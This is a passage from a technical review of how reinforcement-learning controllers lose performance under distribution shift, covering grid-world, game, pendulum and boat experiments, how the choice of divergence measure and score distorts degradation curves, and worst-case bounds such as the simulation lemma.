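A loss can also look gradual because it is plotted against time. In the grid-world experiments of Wibowo and colleagues, an agent learns to reach a goal on a 30 by 30 grid with ten obstacles. The conditions change after 250 episodes, and the agent keeps learning for another 150. The experiments compare DQN and PPO with A2C, another standard method, in five runs each. Each component of the environment changes by only one amount, so the experiments don't show how the loss grows with the size of the shift, but they do show how differently the methods respond. The table gives the average success rate in the 50 episodes before the change and the 150 after it.

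| Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's view shifted by one cell in each direction | 0.96 → 0.44 | 0.81 → 0.56 | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| Obstacles start to move | 0.96 → 0.80 | 0.81 → 0.59 | 0.73 → 0.46 |
| Agent starts from a different side | 0.96 → 0.55 | 0.81 → 0.72 | 0.73 → 0.59 |
| Network outputs rounded | 0.96 → 0.87 | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.73 → 0.81 |

DQN suffers most when its view shifts, and PPO when the obstacles move. PPO was still improving when the changes came and would have improved more without them, so its gains do not mean that the changes helped. Wibowo and colleagues note that results vary widely between runs, and that several of the differences between methods are small by comparison.

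The plotted success rates decline over many episodes partly because each value is an average over the last 50 episodes, which makes the agents' failure look more gradual than it is. A single failure can lower a plotted value by at most 0.02. One episode after DQN's starting side changed, the plotted value had fallen by a mean of exactly 0.020 across the five runs, so every run must have failed at its first attempt.

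Continued learning also makes it harder to interpret one of the widest ranges of shift in this literature that caused no loss of performance. In *Coprocessor Actor Critic*, Pan, Schrum and colleagues (2024) developed a controller that stimulates an injured brain to help a patient move, and tested it on simulated patients and standard control problems. It lost no performance when they changed gravity by up to 40% in a pendulum task and by nearly 30% in a spacecraft-landing task. When they altered the observations instead, it tolerated a shift of 10% with a simulated arm and nearly 40% with a simulated hand.

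The controller trained in the altered environment before and during the test, so these figures are only limited evidence against the claim that learned controllers break at the slightest change. It learned the value of movements in a simulator, then learned online how stimulation produces them. Pan and colleagues credit this online training with helping to compensate for the mismatch. A controller with fixed parameters might have a narrower plateau. The boat's tolerance of 50 pixels of camera noise is better evidence that a fixed policy can withstand a large shift.

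### When a shift appears to help

A few studies report that performance improved. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) named *The Indoor-Training Effect* after the idea that a tennis player might prepare for windy outdoor matches by practising indoors. They wrote versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout simple enough to list every state and the probability of every possible next state. They then added Gaussian noise to these probabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5, and rescaled them to sum to one. In noisy PacMan, a ghost can occasionally appear where no legal move would have taken it. If negative probabilities are treated as zero, about 4% of moves lead to a random state at the lower noise level and about 17% at the higher one.

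Bono and colleagues compared two kinds of agent in the noisy game, one trained in the original game and the other in the noisy game itself. Both learned a table of values rather than a neural network, over 1,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 500 agents. The agent trained without noise scored higher in many of the variants. It also did so when the game changed in ways a player would recognize, such as ghosts that teleport.

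The gain is only relative to the agent trained in the shifted conditions, though. In the PacMan results that Bono and colleagues describe in most detail, both agents scored lower at the higher noise level than at the lower one, so the degradation curve still slopes downwards between those levels. Regret becomes negative if it is measured against the agent trained in the shifted conditions. But that agent isn't necessarily the best possible one, as the retrained traffic controller that lost to its predecessor also showed.

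Bono and colleagues link the effect to exploration. The agent trained without noise tended to do as well as the other agent or better when both had tried much the same actions in the same states, and worse when they had tried different ones. Their correlation analysis is harder to interpret because they report a positive correlation (0.43 in PacMan) between the difference in exploration and the advantage of the agent trained without noise, whereas the group averages imply a negative one.

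Robust-Gymnasium reports another apparent improvement. HalfCheetah policies trained with noisy rewards and run without noise earned 6,812 and 6,351, compared with 5,751 for the policy trained without noise. These are three different policies tested in the same conditions, so the results are evidence about training, not about how a fixed policy degrades.

### From the simulator to the device

The most abrupt failures on hardware came from physics that the training simulator left out. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) used REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods, to train two controllers to balance a pendulum on a motorized cart. One learned on a detailed model of the laboratory device, and the other on a simplified linear model without friction or motor inertia.

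In simulation, the controller from the simplified model balanced the pendulum in both models with similar-looking trajectories, though in the detailed model the cart swung slightly further, past its limit of 0.2 metres from the centre. On the real device, this controller failed in three of five runs. The pendulum fell after about 5 seconds in one, and the cart ran off the track in the other two, after about 4 seconds and almost 30 seconds. In the remaining two runs, the pendulum stayed up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly. The controller from the detailed model balanced the pendulum and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees.

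The first controller performed well on the simplified model, slightly worse on the detailed model and unacceptably on the device, which are progressively further from what it trained on. This fits a plateau followed by a fall, but there is no measure of how far apart the three conditions are, so the device may just be a much bigger step. Xu and Tran suspect that a main cause of the poor performance was the lack of cart friction in the simplified model. Their evidence is a simulated sensitivity analysis, and they did not test this by adding friction to that model and retraining.

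Easy starting positions also partly explain the plateau in simulation. Xu and Tran ran the controllers from about 81,000 more difficult starts, with the pendulum tilted or already moving. The controller from the simplified model succeeded from 33% of them in its own model and from 20% in the detailed one, while the controller trained on the detailed model succeeded from 57%. Xu and Tran chose many of these starts close to ones that had already worked, so the percentages are useful only for comparison. The comparison still shows a substantial loss that tests from a nearly upright position had barely revealed.

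Batista and colleagues found a similar weakness in the boat, whose motor electronics limit how quickly the thrust command can change. They trained a separate policy in a simulator without this limit. On the water, it swung from side to side, used almost twice the energy and reached 11 of 15 targets. Delaying the position signal by 100 milliseconds reduced this to 9, but had no clear effect on the policy trained with the limit. That second policy reached only one fewer target when a thruster's power was halved, which looks like a much larger change than a brief lag in the motor.

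### The shapes compared

The table below lists the tests and their comparators. A comparator is a second controller tested under the same shift or, where the agent keeps learning, a parallel run without the shift. The number of levels includes the unshifted condition unless noted otherwise.

| Study | Shift | Levels | Shape | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and colleagues | Boat, weaker thruster | 4 | Success flat, with one miss at the last level; energy rises faster and faster | None |
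| Batista and colleagues | Boat, camera noise | 4 | Success and accuracy flat; turning rises steadily | None |
| Batista and colleagues | Boat, off-centre load | 3 | Success flat; energy has a steep first step on water, a steady rise in simulation | None |
| Wibowo and colleagues, from Robust-Gymnasium | Running robot, observation noise | 3 | Steep first step | None |
| Wibowo and colleagues, from Robust-Gymnasium | Running robot, action noise | 3 | Nearly steady decline | None |
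| Wibowo and colleagues, from RL-ViGen | Driving, weather and lighting | 4, unmeasured | Differs by learning method | Other methods, none retrained |
| Wibowo and colleagues | Grid world, five components | 2 | No shape, learning continues | Same method without the shift |
| Pan and colleagues | Pendulum, gravity | Up to 40% | Plateau, learning continues | None retrained from scratch |
| Bono and colleagues | Games, transition noise | 2 noise levels | Lower score at higher noise | Agent trained in the noisy game |
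| Xu and Tran | Pendulum, model to device | 3, unmeasured | Held in simulation, failed on the device | Controller trained on a better model |

In the same runs of the boat, success and energy follow different curves as the shift grows. Success requires a final distance within 0.15 metres, so an increase from 0.04 to 0.08 metres does not affect it. Pass-or-fail scores tend to stay flat and then fall suddenly even when the underlying error grows smoothly, as the next section explains.

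Few of these tests include a comparison that could separate losses caused by a poor policy from losses caused by a harder task. The boat with a weak thruster would need more energy under any controller that kept the same speed and course. For the running robot, the results that Wibowo and colleagues present don't show how much of the lost return a policy trained with noisy sensors would recover. The losses in the table are therefore mostly performance drops, as they were at the traffic signal in Orem.

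Researchers' choices about what to test and report probably also bias the published evidence. Those who argue for better simulators or more robust training need an ordinary controller that fails, and have little reason to report a shift that makes no difference. Benchmark designers also have reason to choose levels at which methods differ, which leaves out the small shifts that every method tolerates. These incentives would make steep losses look more common than they are. Researchers presenting a new controller have the opposite incentive, to report the range over which it works, and this would make plateaus look wider. Bono and colleagues mostly illustrate their effect with games in which it occurred. When they turn to explaining it, they bring in a PacMan grid where it did not occur.

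A study that reports every condition it tested gives a better idea of how often failure happens than one that reports only the failures. Batista and colleagues list 28 results, from 14 conditions each tested in simulation and on water. The boat missed at least one target in five of them, and four of those five came from the policy trained without the limit on thrust changes. The policy trained with the limit reached every target in 23 of its 24 results.

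## Can the choice of measure alone make the degradation look non-linear?

It can if the loss changes smoothly with the shift. Measuring the shift on a different scale can turn a straight line into a curve, or a curve into a straight line, even though the controller and its losses stay the same. Some of the shapes in the previous section, such as the steep first step that levels off, may therefore be partly due to the choice of scale.

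### One set of runs on three scales

Suppose a controller loses 10 seconds for every 0.01 of shift in some measure d. A second researcher records the same shifts as d², and a third as √d.

| Loss (s) | d | d² | √d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.20 |

The loss is a straight line when plotted against d. Plotting the same loss against d² puts a quarter of it in the first sixteenth of the axis, so the controller seems to degrade quickly at small shifts and more slowly after that. Plotting it against √d puts only a quarter of the loss in the first half of the axis, so the curve starts gently and steepens.

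Common measures differ in this way. Suppose eight movements carry equal traffic, and 0.01 of the total moves from one movement to another. Total variation (TV) is then 0.01 and KL divergence is 0.0008. Moving 0.02 gives a TV of 0.02 and a KL of 0.0032, and moving 0.04 gives a TV of 0.04 and a KL of 0.0135. Each time TV doubles, KL roughly quadruples.

### Shifts that one measure treats as equal

Squaring a measure keeps the conditions in the same order, but switching to a different measure may reorder them. Moving 0.02 of the traffic from one movement to another gives an L1 distance of 0.04. Moving 0.02 from each of four movements to the other four gives 0.16, although the largest share difference is 0.02 in both cases. In an hour with 4,000 vehicles, the first shift changes the movement of 80 vehicles and the second changes that of 320. Using a true Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance doesn't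 solve the problem, because its value depends on how the movements are numbered.

The simple queue model from the traffic section shows how much the choice of measure can matter. At a load of 0.83, shifting a 0.02 share of traffic from one movement to another adds 47% to the average time at the intersection. Making the same shift in all four pairs of movements adds 189%, because each pair contributes equally. The largest share difference is 0.02 in both cases, so a plot against that measure puts both losses at the same horizontal position.

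L1 is not always the better measure, though. The table below compares the shift across all eight movements with a shift of 0.03 from one movement to another, using the same queue model at two loads.

| Shift | Largest share difference | L1 | Added time, load 0.60 | Added time, load 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 from each of four movements to the other four | 0.02 | 0.16 | 10% | 61% |
| 0.03 from one movement to another | 0.03 | 0.06 | 6% | 84% |

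The shift with the larger L1 distance does more harm in light traffic, but near capacity the shift with the larger single difference does more, because one nearly overloaded queue dominates the average. Tonguz and Taschin similarly defend their measure by arguing that small changes in a movement may hardly matter while a large change in one movement can, which is reasonable for a busy intersection. But because the ranking of the two shifts reverses with the load, no measure based on traffic shares alone can rank them correctly in both cases.

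### The two measures in the traffic study

In an appendix, Tonguz and Taschin compare their KS distance, the largest difference in any one share, with L1, which they call the cumulative difference. When the KS distance increases sixfold, from 0.02 to 0.12, L1 only about doubles from its initial value of 0.12.

The shift is therefore larger than it looks when given as 0.02. L1 counts each vehicle that changes movement twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so 0.12 means that 6% of the traffic moved, or about 240 of the 3,978 vehicles. No share changed by more than 0.02, so at least three movements must have gained traffic and at least three must have lost it. With three pairs of movements, each with one gaining and one losing traffic, a load of only about 0.78 is enough to add 42% to the average time in the queue model, compared with nearly 0.83 for a single pair. The intersection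 could have had somewhat more spare capacity than the earlier example assumed.

The appendix also changes the shape of the curve, even though the agent and the runs are the same. Tonguz and Taschin describe performance as linear in KS distance, but point out that it would not be linear in the cumulative difference (L1). If each 0.02 of KS distance adds 42% of the original travel time, the first 0.12 of L1 adds 42% and the second 0.12 adds 210%, so the curve is five times as steep in its second half.

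Neither axis gives the true shape of the degradation, because the traffic mixes differ in how the change is spread across movements as well as in its size. The mix at 0.02 spreads the change over at least six movements. At 0.12, where L1 is about twice the KS distance, one movement must have changed by nearly as much as all the opposite changes combined. The higher travel time there could come from the larger shift or from its concentration in one movement. Tonguz and Taschin tested only one mix at each distance in their largest experiment, and separating these effects would require several mixes at each distance.

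### The square-root law for KL

Large losses at tiny KL values are common for a mathematical reason. KL is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If a parameter such as a service rate changes by a small amount ε, a smooth curve of KL against ε has its lowest point at ε = 0 and must be flat there. The first term that matters is therefore the square:

KL ≈ ½ I ε²

Here I is the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the distribution depends on the parameter. The return has no such reason to be flat at the training conditions. Training adjusts the policy to the conditions, but the conditions themselves could usually be easier or harder. For small changes in the harder direction, the loss is roughly proportional to the change, cε. Combining the two gives

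loss ≈ c √(2 KL / I)

*Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) gives an example from queueing. When service times are exponentially distributed, KL is roughly half the square of the relative change in the service rate. A 10% change gives a KL of about 0.005, and a 1% change gives about 0.00005. KL is therefore a hundred times smaller for the 1% change, but the effect on waiting times is only about ten times smaller.

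This derivation covers a change in one parameter. Lam's main question is how bad the result can get under any distribution within a given KL of the original one. The worst distribution multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor that grows exponentially with its cost, so expensive outcomes become more frequent. For a single random draw and a small KL limit, the worst expected cost exceeds the original one by about

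√(2 × KL × variance of the cost)

If the cost has a standard deviation of 30 seconds, a KL of 0.005 allows an increase of up to 3 seconds. A KL a hundred times smaller, 0.00005, still allows 0.3 seconds. The next term in Lam's formula is proportional to KL itself and depends on how skewed the costs are. Lam concludes that the square root of KL is the correct scale for the first-order effect of a wrong model. He also proves that, per unit of √KL, no change in a single parameter can initially raise the cost faster than the worst case.

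Lam studies a simulated queue using a version of the formula extended to costs that depend on many draws. The queue has five servers, and customers arrive at 70% of capacity. The 100th customer has a probability of 0.084 of waiting longer than one average service time. If the distribution of service times changes by a KL of 0.005, this probability could rise by about 81%, to about 0.15. A KL of 0.00005 could still raise it by 8%. With a single server and a KL of 0.005, the probability could rise by 23%, from 0.52 to 0.64. These KL values are for one service time, but the change applies to every customer, so a KL of 0.005 per customer becomes a total shift of 0.5 over 100 customers.

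Several other measures lead to the same square root. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) derives it for a distance based on squared differences in probability. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) extends it to a wider family of divergences as an approximation for small shifts. For KL, the formula is exact if the outcomes are Gaussian and the cost is linear. With TV, however, the expected cost can rise by at most the cost's range multiplied by TV, so for small shifts the worst-case loss grows linearly with TV but with the square root of KL.

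*Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) applies the square-root formula to each step of a decision process. If the transition probabilities can change by a KL of up to δ, the expected value of the next state falls by up to √(2δ) times its standard deviation, with an error proportional to δ. Wang and Zhang tested the approximation on a small inventory problem with random demand. As δ rose from 0.01 to 0.5, the error grew roughly linearly, as the theory predicts. The results show that the square root captures the leading effect in a multi-step decision process as well as for a single random draw. They are not degradation curves for a fixed controller, because the policy prepares for the worst case in advance.

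A plot of loss against KL will thus often be extremely steep near zero, even for a controller whose loss is proportional to the physical change. This steepness is not evidence of fragility, and the coefficient in front of √KL is more informative. In Lam's queues, this coefficient divided by the original probability of a long wait rises from 3.2 with one server to 11.5 with five. Long waits are rarer with five servers, so the rarer event is also more sensitive in relative terms.

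### Noise and ceilings

KL also depends on how noisy the system is. For two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation σ and centres a distance Δ apart,

KL = Δ² / (2σ²)

In the earlier example, a car rolls 9.9 metres in a second instead of 10. KL for this same 10-centimetre shortfall depends on how much the car's position varies. It is 0.005 if the standard deviation is 1 metre, 0.5 if it is 0.1 metres, and 50 if it is 0.01 metres.

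Stein, Datar and Ay (2026), in *Well-Posed KL-Regularized Control via Wasserstein and Kalman-Wasserstein KL Divergences*, describe the same problem in control design. Some methods use KL to penalize a controller for changing how a system would move without control. In linear systems with Gaussian noise, this penalty is proportional to the square of the control and inversely proportional to the noise variance, so it becomes infinite as the noise vanishes. They propose alternatives based on the Wasserstein distance, which remain finite. In degradation curves, a KL of 0.005 in one system and 0.5 in another may therefore describe the same physical change. Comparing the two controllers at equal KL would make the one in the less noisy system look more robust than it is.

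TV has a different defect because it stays at 1 once two distributions no longer overlap, as the earlier example from Wang and colleagues showed. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a test distribution that moves towards the edge of a grid as a parameter grows, bringing TV closer to 1. On a larger grid, the test positions could move further away and performance could keep falling, but TV would not change. All the additional losses would then be plotted at TV = 1, and a gradual decline would look like a sudden drop.

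### The choice of performance score

The performance measure on the vertical axis can also make a curve look non-linear. Across the four real hours in Orem, the step from 2–3 pm to 5–6 pm accounts for an eighth of the total fall in throughput but 57% of the total rise in travel time. A vehicle that fails to cross within the hour lowers throughput by the same amount whether it is one minute late or thirty, whereas travel time has no upper limit.

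Taking logarithms also changes the shape of the curve. If every step of shift multiplies travel time by 1.42, the increase in seconds gets larger with each step, but the logarithm of travel time rises by 0.35 every time. The answer to the earlier question of whether delay in Orem grows linearly or exponentially therefore depends partly on whether we plot travel time or its logarithm.

Success rates turn a steady change into an S-shaped curve. The robot boat succeeds if it comes within 0.15 metres of its target. For a hypothetical boat, the average final distance from the target grows by 0.03 metres with each step of shift, from 0.06 to 0.21 metres, and individual attempts vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.03 metres. Its success rate would be 99.9%, 97.7%, 84%, 50%, 16% and 2%. The first step lowers the rate by 2 percentage points and the third lowers it by 34, although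 the average distance grows by the same amount each time. If the standard deviation were only 0.01 metres, two steps would take the rate from 99.9% to 50% and then to 0.1%.

Small samples make the flat part look even flatter. A boat with a true success rate of 97.7% has about a 70% chance of reaching all 15 targets in a test. The average final distance would show the decline sooner. The drop in success can still matter in practice, since a boat that passes too far from a bottle does not collect it, but the drop is not evidence that the controller's behaviour changed abruptly.

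Averaging can do the opposite and hide abrupt failures. Suppose a controller is tested from 100 starting positions and fails suddenly from each one, but at a different shift. If these breaking points are evenly spaced, the average success rate declines in a nearly straight line, although no single position shows a gradual decline. In Xu and Tran's pendulum simulations, each start either succeeded or failed, so the fall from 33% to 20% appears only in the average over about 81,000 starts.

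The 42% from Orem could also hide sudden rises, because it is an average over many scenarios with thirteen different volumes. A movement might run out of capacity at a different KS distance for each volume, and averaging these rises would produce a smooth slope. The running robot's nearly steady decline under action noise could mean that all runs slowed a little more at each noise level, or that a growing share failed outright. Plotting individual runs would distinguish these cases.

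### Drop and regret near zero

The performance drop and the regret can have different shapes even in the same runs. Suppose a controller has one setting k, such as additional green time for a left turn, and the best value of k equals the shift δ. Let the average travel time in seconds be

T = 75 + 500δ + 10,000(k − δ)²

The term 500δ is additional delay that no setting can avoid. The last term is the delay added by a poor setting. A controller trained at δ = 0 has k = 0 and keeps that value.

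| Shift δ | Performance drop (s) | Regret (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 14 | 4 |
| 0.04 | 36 | 16 |

When the shift doubles, the drop slightly more than doubles, while the regret quadruples. Regret grows slowly at first because a setting close to the best one performs almost as well. The drop is first order in δ, and the regret is second order.

*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves a result of this kind for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. It considers a controller that treats an estimated model as exact. The gap between this controller's cost and the optimal controller's cost scales as the square of the error in the model's parameters, so reducing the error tenfold reduces the gap about a hundredfold. The guarantee for an earlier method by Dean and colleagues was only linear in the error. Mania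 and colleagues' result also covers systems in which the controller sees only part of the state.

For a small parameter change, regret and KL both grow with the square of the change, so a plot of regret against KL is roughly straight near zero. In the same runs, however, the performance drop grows with the square root of KL.

The flat start requires that the policy was optimal in training and that performance changes smoothly. Trained networks are often not optimal even in training, so their regret is above zero before any shift and can rise or fall in proportion to the shift. The retrained traffic agent that did worse than its predecessor shows how far from optimal a trained policy can be.

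The traffic agent in Orem does not meet the second condition in any single situation either, because it chooses among eight separate actions. Its regret stays at zero until the shift is large enough to make a different action better, and then rises in a straight line. But the size of shift at which this happens differs between situations. If these sizes are evenly spread, the average regret over all situations is again a smooth curve that starts flat.

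Nearly all the studies so far measure the drop, so we should expect them to show a loss from the first small shift, even with a well-trained controller. A regret curve that was steep at zero shift would be more surprising, and would suggest a poorly trained policy or an abrupt change in the system.

### What a change of scale leaves intact

Stretching or compressing an axis cannot change the order of the conditions along it, so it cannot remove a reversal. The agent in Orem performed best near 4,000 vehicles and worse with either more or fewer, and no rescaling of the volume turns this into a steady decline. Replacing the volume with its distance from 4,000 can hide the pattern, however, because distance is unsigned and doesn't distinguish lighter traffic from heavier. KS, L1 and KL are also unsigned and have the same drawback.

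A jump in the loss also remains a jump on any continuous scale. For example, the loss might jump from 5 to 50 seconds between two shifts that are arbitrarily close together. A control loop that reaches its stability limit can produce such a jump even at a small KL. But we cannot tell a jump from a steep slope by testing at a few widely spaced levels, as in the tests on the running robot.

Comparisons between controllers on the same axis are similarly safe, as in the driving benchmark, where the levels had no measured distances between them.

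The spread of losses among shifts of equal measured size is perhaps the most useful of these features, because it shows how much the measure leaves out. In Orem, travel time differed by a factor of two between two hours with almost the same KS distance. Lam compared six ways of altering the service times in a single-server queue. At equal KL, the two that kept the average service time unchanged affected waiting much less than the others. Rescaling KL would move all six results along the horizontal axis together, without changing the differences between them. When the spread is this wide, a curve drawn through one shift at each level depends heavily on which shifts the researchers chose.

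## How much can a small change at every step add up to over a long run?

The square-root law applies to a single comparison between two distributions. A controller that acts once a second encounters the changed conditions 3,600 times in an hour, and each step starts from the state the previous step produced. A change that is barely measurable in one step can therefore eliminate most of the return if its effects last long enough.

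### The simulation lemma

The standard result on this question, now called the simulation lemma, comes from research on exploration, where a program has to plan with an imperfect model of its environment. Kearns and Singh introduced it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). The lemma compares one policy's value, meaning its expected return from a given starting state, in two environments. These can also be the training conditions and the conditions of use.

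Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the rewards themselves don't change. In each state, the probabilities of the next state change by an L1 distance of at most e. Then

|V_train − V_use| ≤ γe / (2(1 − γ)²)

Lobel and Parr (2024) give the lemma in this form in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The 2002 version put a limit on each probability separately. The probabilities in the formula include the policy's choice of action, so a faulty sensor that changes the policy's actions counts towards e just as a wet road does.

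The effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the return, is 1/(1 − γ). This is also the largest possible value, since a reward of 1 at every step adds up to that amount. With γ = 0.99, both are 100.

The horizon appears squared because the shift can reduce reward at every step, and each step's effect can last for the rest of the run. An L1 change of e moves at most e/2 of the probability to different next states. In a wrong state, the controller can lose all the reward it would have earned from then on, which is at most 1/(1 − γ). Summing this loss over the discounted steps gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

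Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that a change in the rewards has a much smaller effect than a change in the dynamics. If each reward falls by 0.02, the total loss at γ = 0.99 is at most 2 out of 100, because a lower reward now doesn't affect where the system goes next. For an L1 change of 0.02 in the dynamics, the lemma allows a loss of 99.

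### A tighter bound

For a change of 0.04, the lemma bounds the loss at 198, although the largest possible loss is 100. Lobel and Parr attribute this to how the usual proof adds up the differences. It assumes that a further e of the distribution can go wrong at every step, so the sum eventually exceeds the total probability. With e = 0.02, the L1 distance between the two state distributions would reach its maximum of 2 after 100 steps.

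They avoid the problem by tracking the overlap of the two distributions, meaning the sum over all states of the smaller of the two probabilities. Overlap equals 1 minus half the L1 distance. Both environments start in the same state, so the overlap is 1 at first. From any shared state, the two sets of next-state probabilities overlap by at least 1 − e/2. At least that fraction of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps it is no smaller than

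(1 − e/2)ᵗ

After 100 steps with e = 0.02, at least 37% of the distribution is still shared.

The expected reward is the same within the overlap. Outside it, the worst case is a reward of 1 in training and 0 in use, so the loss at step t is at most 1 − (1 − e/2)ᵗ. Discounting these losses and adding them up gives

loss ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e/2))

As a share of the maximum value, this is

1 − (1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − e/2))

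| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Largest loss, e = 0.02 | Largest loss, e = 0.04 | Largest loss, e = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 8% | 15% | 31% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50% | 66% | 83% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91% | 95% | 98% |

The worst-case loss curve is steepest at zero and then flattens. At γ = 0.99, the first 0.02 of shift can remove 50% of the maximum value, and the next 0.02 adds only 17 percentage points to that loss. The original lemma's bound is the straight line tangent to this curve at zero, so the two nearly agree for very small shifts.

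The initial rise in loss looks even steeper if an engineer measures the shift by KL divergence, because Pinsker's inequality limits the L1 distance to √(2 KL). A KL of 0.00005 per step allows an L1 distance of up to 0.01, which at γ = 0.99 allows a loss of up to 33%.

The lemma also limits how abruptly performance can change, because it applies between any two sets of conditions, even when both are shifted. At γ = 0.99, if two environments differ by an L1 distance of 0.0002 per step, their values differ by at most 1% of the maximum. Value can therefore change very steeply with this distance, but it can't jump. A jump would require an endless run without discounting, or unbounded costs, which can arise when a control loop loses stability.

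### A two-state example

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound, which proves that no smaller bound is possible. The case has two states, one that earns 1 at every step and one that earns nothing. In training, the system stays in the first state forever. In use, it moves to the second state with probability e/2 at each step and never comes back. This is like a walking robot that earns a point for every second on its feet and can't get up after a fall.

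With e = 0.02, the robot has a 1% chance of falling each second. At γ = 0.99, its value in training is 100. In use it is

1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.3

so the robot loses half its value. Lobel and Parr explain this by treating the shift as extra discounting. A discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance at each step that the run ends. The fall adds another chance of almost the same size, so the robot can expect to earn for about half as long.

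This also explains why the curve flattens. A robot that falls after 20 seconds on average has already lost most of the run, so it loses little more if it falls after 10. Whether a shift is large or small depends on how it compares with 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, the run would probably have ended long before the fall, so the same 1% chance of falling at each step reduces the return by only 8%.

The loss of 50% at e = 0.02 is close to the Orem result only by coincidence, because the 0.02 in Orem is not an L1 distance. The two traffic mixes were about 0.12 apart in L1. With 1.1 vehicles arriving per second, e would be up to about 0.13 per one-second step. If γ was 0.99, the lemma would allow a loss of 87% of the maximum return. The size of the shift therefore didn't guarantee a small loss, but the lemma can't explain why the loss in Orem was as large as it was. The lemma also applies to return, which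 is a different quantity from travel time.

### Why the bound is a ceiling

The loss reaches the bound only if the shift is at its full size in every state that matters, it moves the system from states with the maximum reward to states with no reward, and the system never recovers. A shift of the same size that sends the robot along a slightly different path at the same speed does not lower the return. The bound applies to gains as well as losses, so an L1 change of 0.02 could instead double the return of a robot that used to fall.

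A real degradation curve can have any shape beneath the ceiling, as long as it doesn't change more abruptly than the limit allows. It could stay level and then fall, or it could be a straight line. The flattening curve applies to one kind of failure, where each step carries a small, constant risk of something irreversible.

The bound limits the performance drop. Lobel and Parr show that regret, the amount by which a policy that was optimal in training falls short of the best policy for the new conditions, is at most twice that bound. At e = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, this limit on regret is 99% of the maximum value, so it rules out almost nothing.

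### Errors measured as distances

The simulation lemma is of little use for a simulator without randomness, such as the one with the rolling car, because any change in its dynamics gives the maximum L1 distance of 2. At γ = 0.99, the ceiling is 99% whether the car rolls 10 centimetres or 8 metres short. Bounds based on the Wasserstein distance distinguish these cases, and they depend on whether the system shrinks or magnifies errors over time.

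Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, derive such a bound. Let w be the largest Wasserstein distance between the old and new outcomes of one step, from any state. Let L be the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states, which mathematicians call the Lipschitz constant. After one step, the two systems are at most w apart. The second step multiplies this gap by up to L and adds up to w again. After t steps, the gap is at most

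w(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹)

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5w | 9.9w | 10w |
| 1 | 10w | 50w | 100w |
| 1.1 | 16w | 1,164w | about 138,000w |

For the car that rolls 10 centimetres short each second, w is 0.1 metres. If L is 0.9, perhaps because the controller steers back towards a planned position, the car is never more than a metre off. After 50 seconds, it could be up to 5 metres off with L = 1 and up to 116 metres off with L = 1.1.

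Asadi and colleagues state the result for a fixed sequence of actions. For a controller that responds to the state, L has to describe the whole closed loop. A good policy can make L smaller than it is for the uncontrolled system. A policy that switches between separate actions, like the traffic signal in Orem, can make L infinite, because two almost identical queues may lead to different green lights. The bound is then uninformative, even though the signal may work well.

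The bound is exact when the system is linear and the error pushes in the same direction at every step, as a steady side wind would. Errors in varying directions partly cancel. With L = 1 and independent pushes of size w, equally likely to go left or right, the typical gap after 50 steps is about 7w instead of 50w.

Asadi and colleagues also turn the gap into a loss of value. If the reward changes by at most K for each unit of distance, the loss is at most

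γKw / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL))

provided that L is below 1/γ. With L = 1, the denominator is (1 − γ)², so the squared horizon returns. With a smaller L, errors fade, and the second factor depends mostly on how quickly they do so. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and each metre of error lowers the reward by 0.01. The 10-centimetre shortfall can then cost at most 0.9% of the maximum value with L = 0.9, but 9.9% with L = 1. With L = 1.1, the formula gives no limit at all.

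For a fixed L and number of steps, these bounds are proportional to w, so doubling the shift only doubles the bound, even though the gap may grow exponentially over time. Accumulation alone therefore makes the loss rise steeply with the shift, but not faster than linearly. The exception is a shift that alters the feedback, because the error then grows with distance from the operating point. If a motor responds 5% more strongly than in training, the difference might be 0.05 metres when the system is 1 metre off course and 5 metres when it is 100 metres off, so no single small w covers both.

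Wasserstein distance is a better guide to the loss than TV or KL only if nearby states have similar values. Asadi and colleagues compared the three in 100,000 random ten-state systems. Wasserstein distance predicted the error in value well when the reward rose steadily with the state's number, but had no advantage when the rewards were random. Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, object more generally to assuming that value changes smoothly with the state. A robot that leans slightly too far may fall and lose all its future rewards, while one that leans slightly less recovers.

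### Assumptions that prevent exponential growth

A more recent bound rules out exponential growth by assumption. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, study how much value an agent gives up by taking its chosen action instead of the best one, added up over a run of H steps. They bound the part of the difference between training and deployment that comes from the environment by

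A · H · W₀ + A(B + 1) · H² · W

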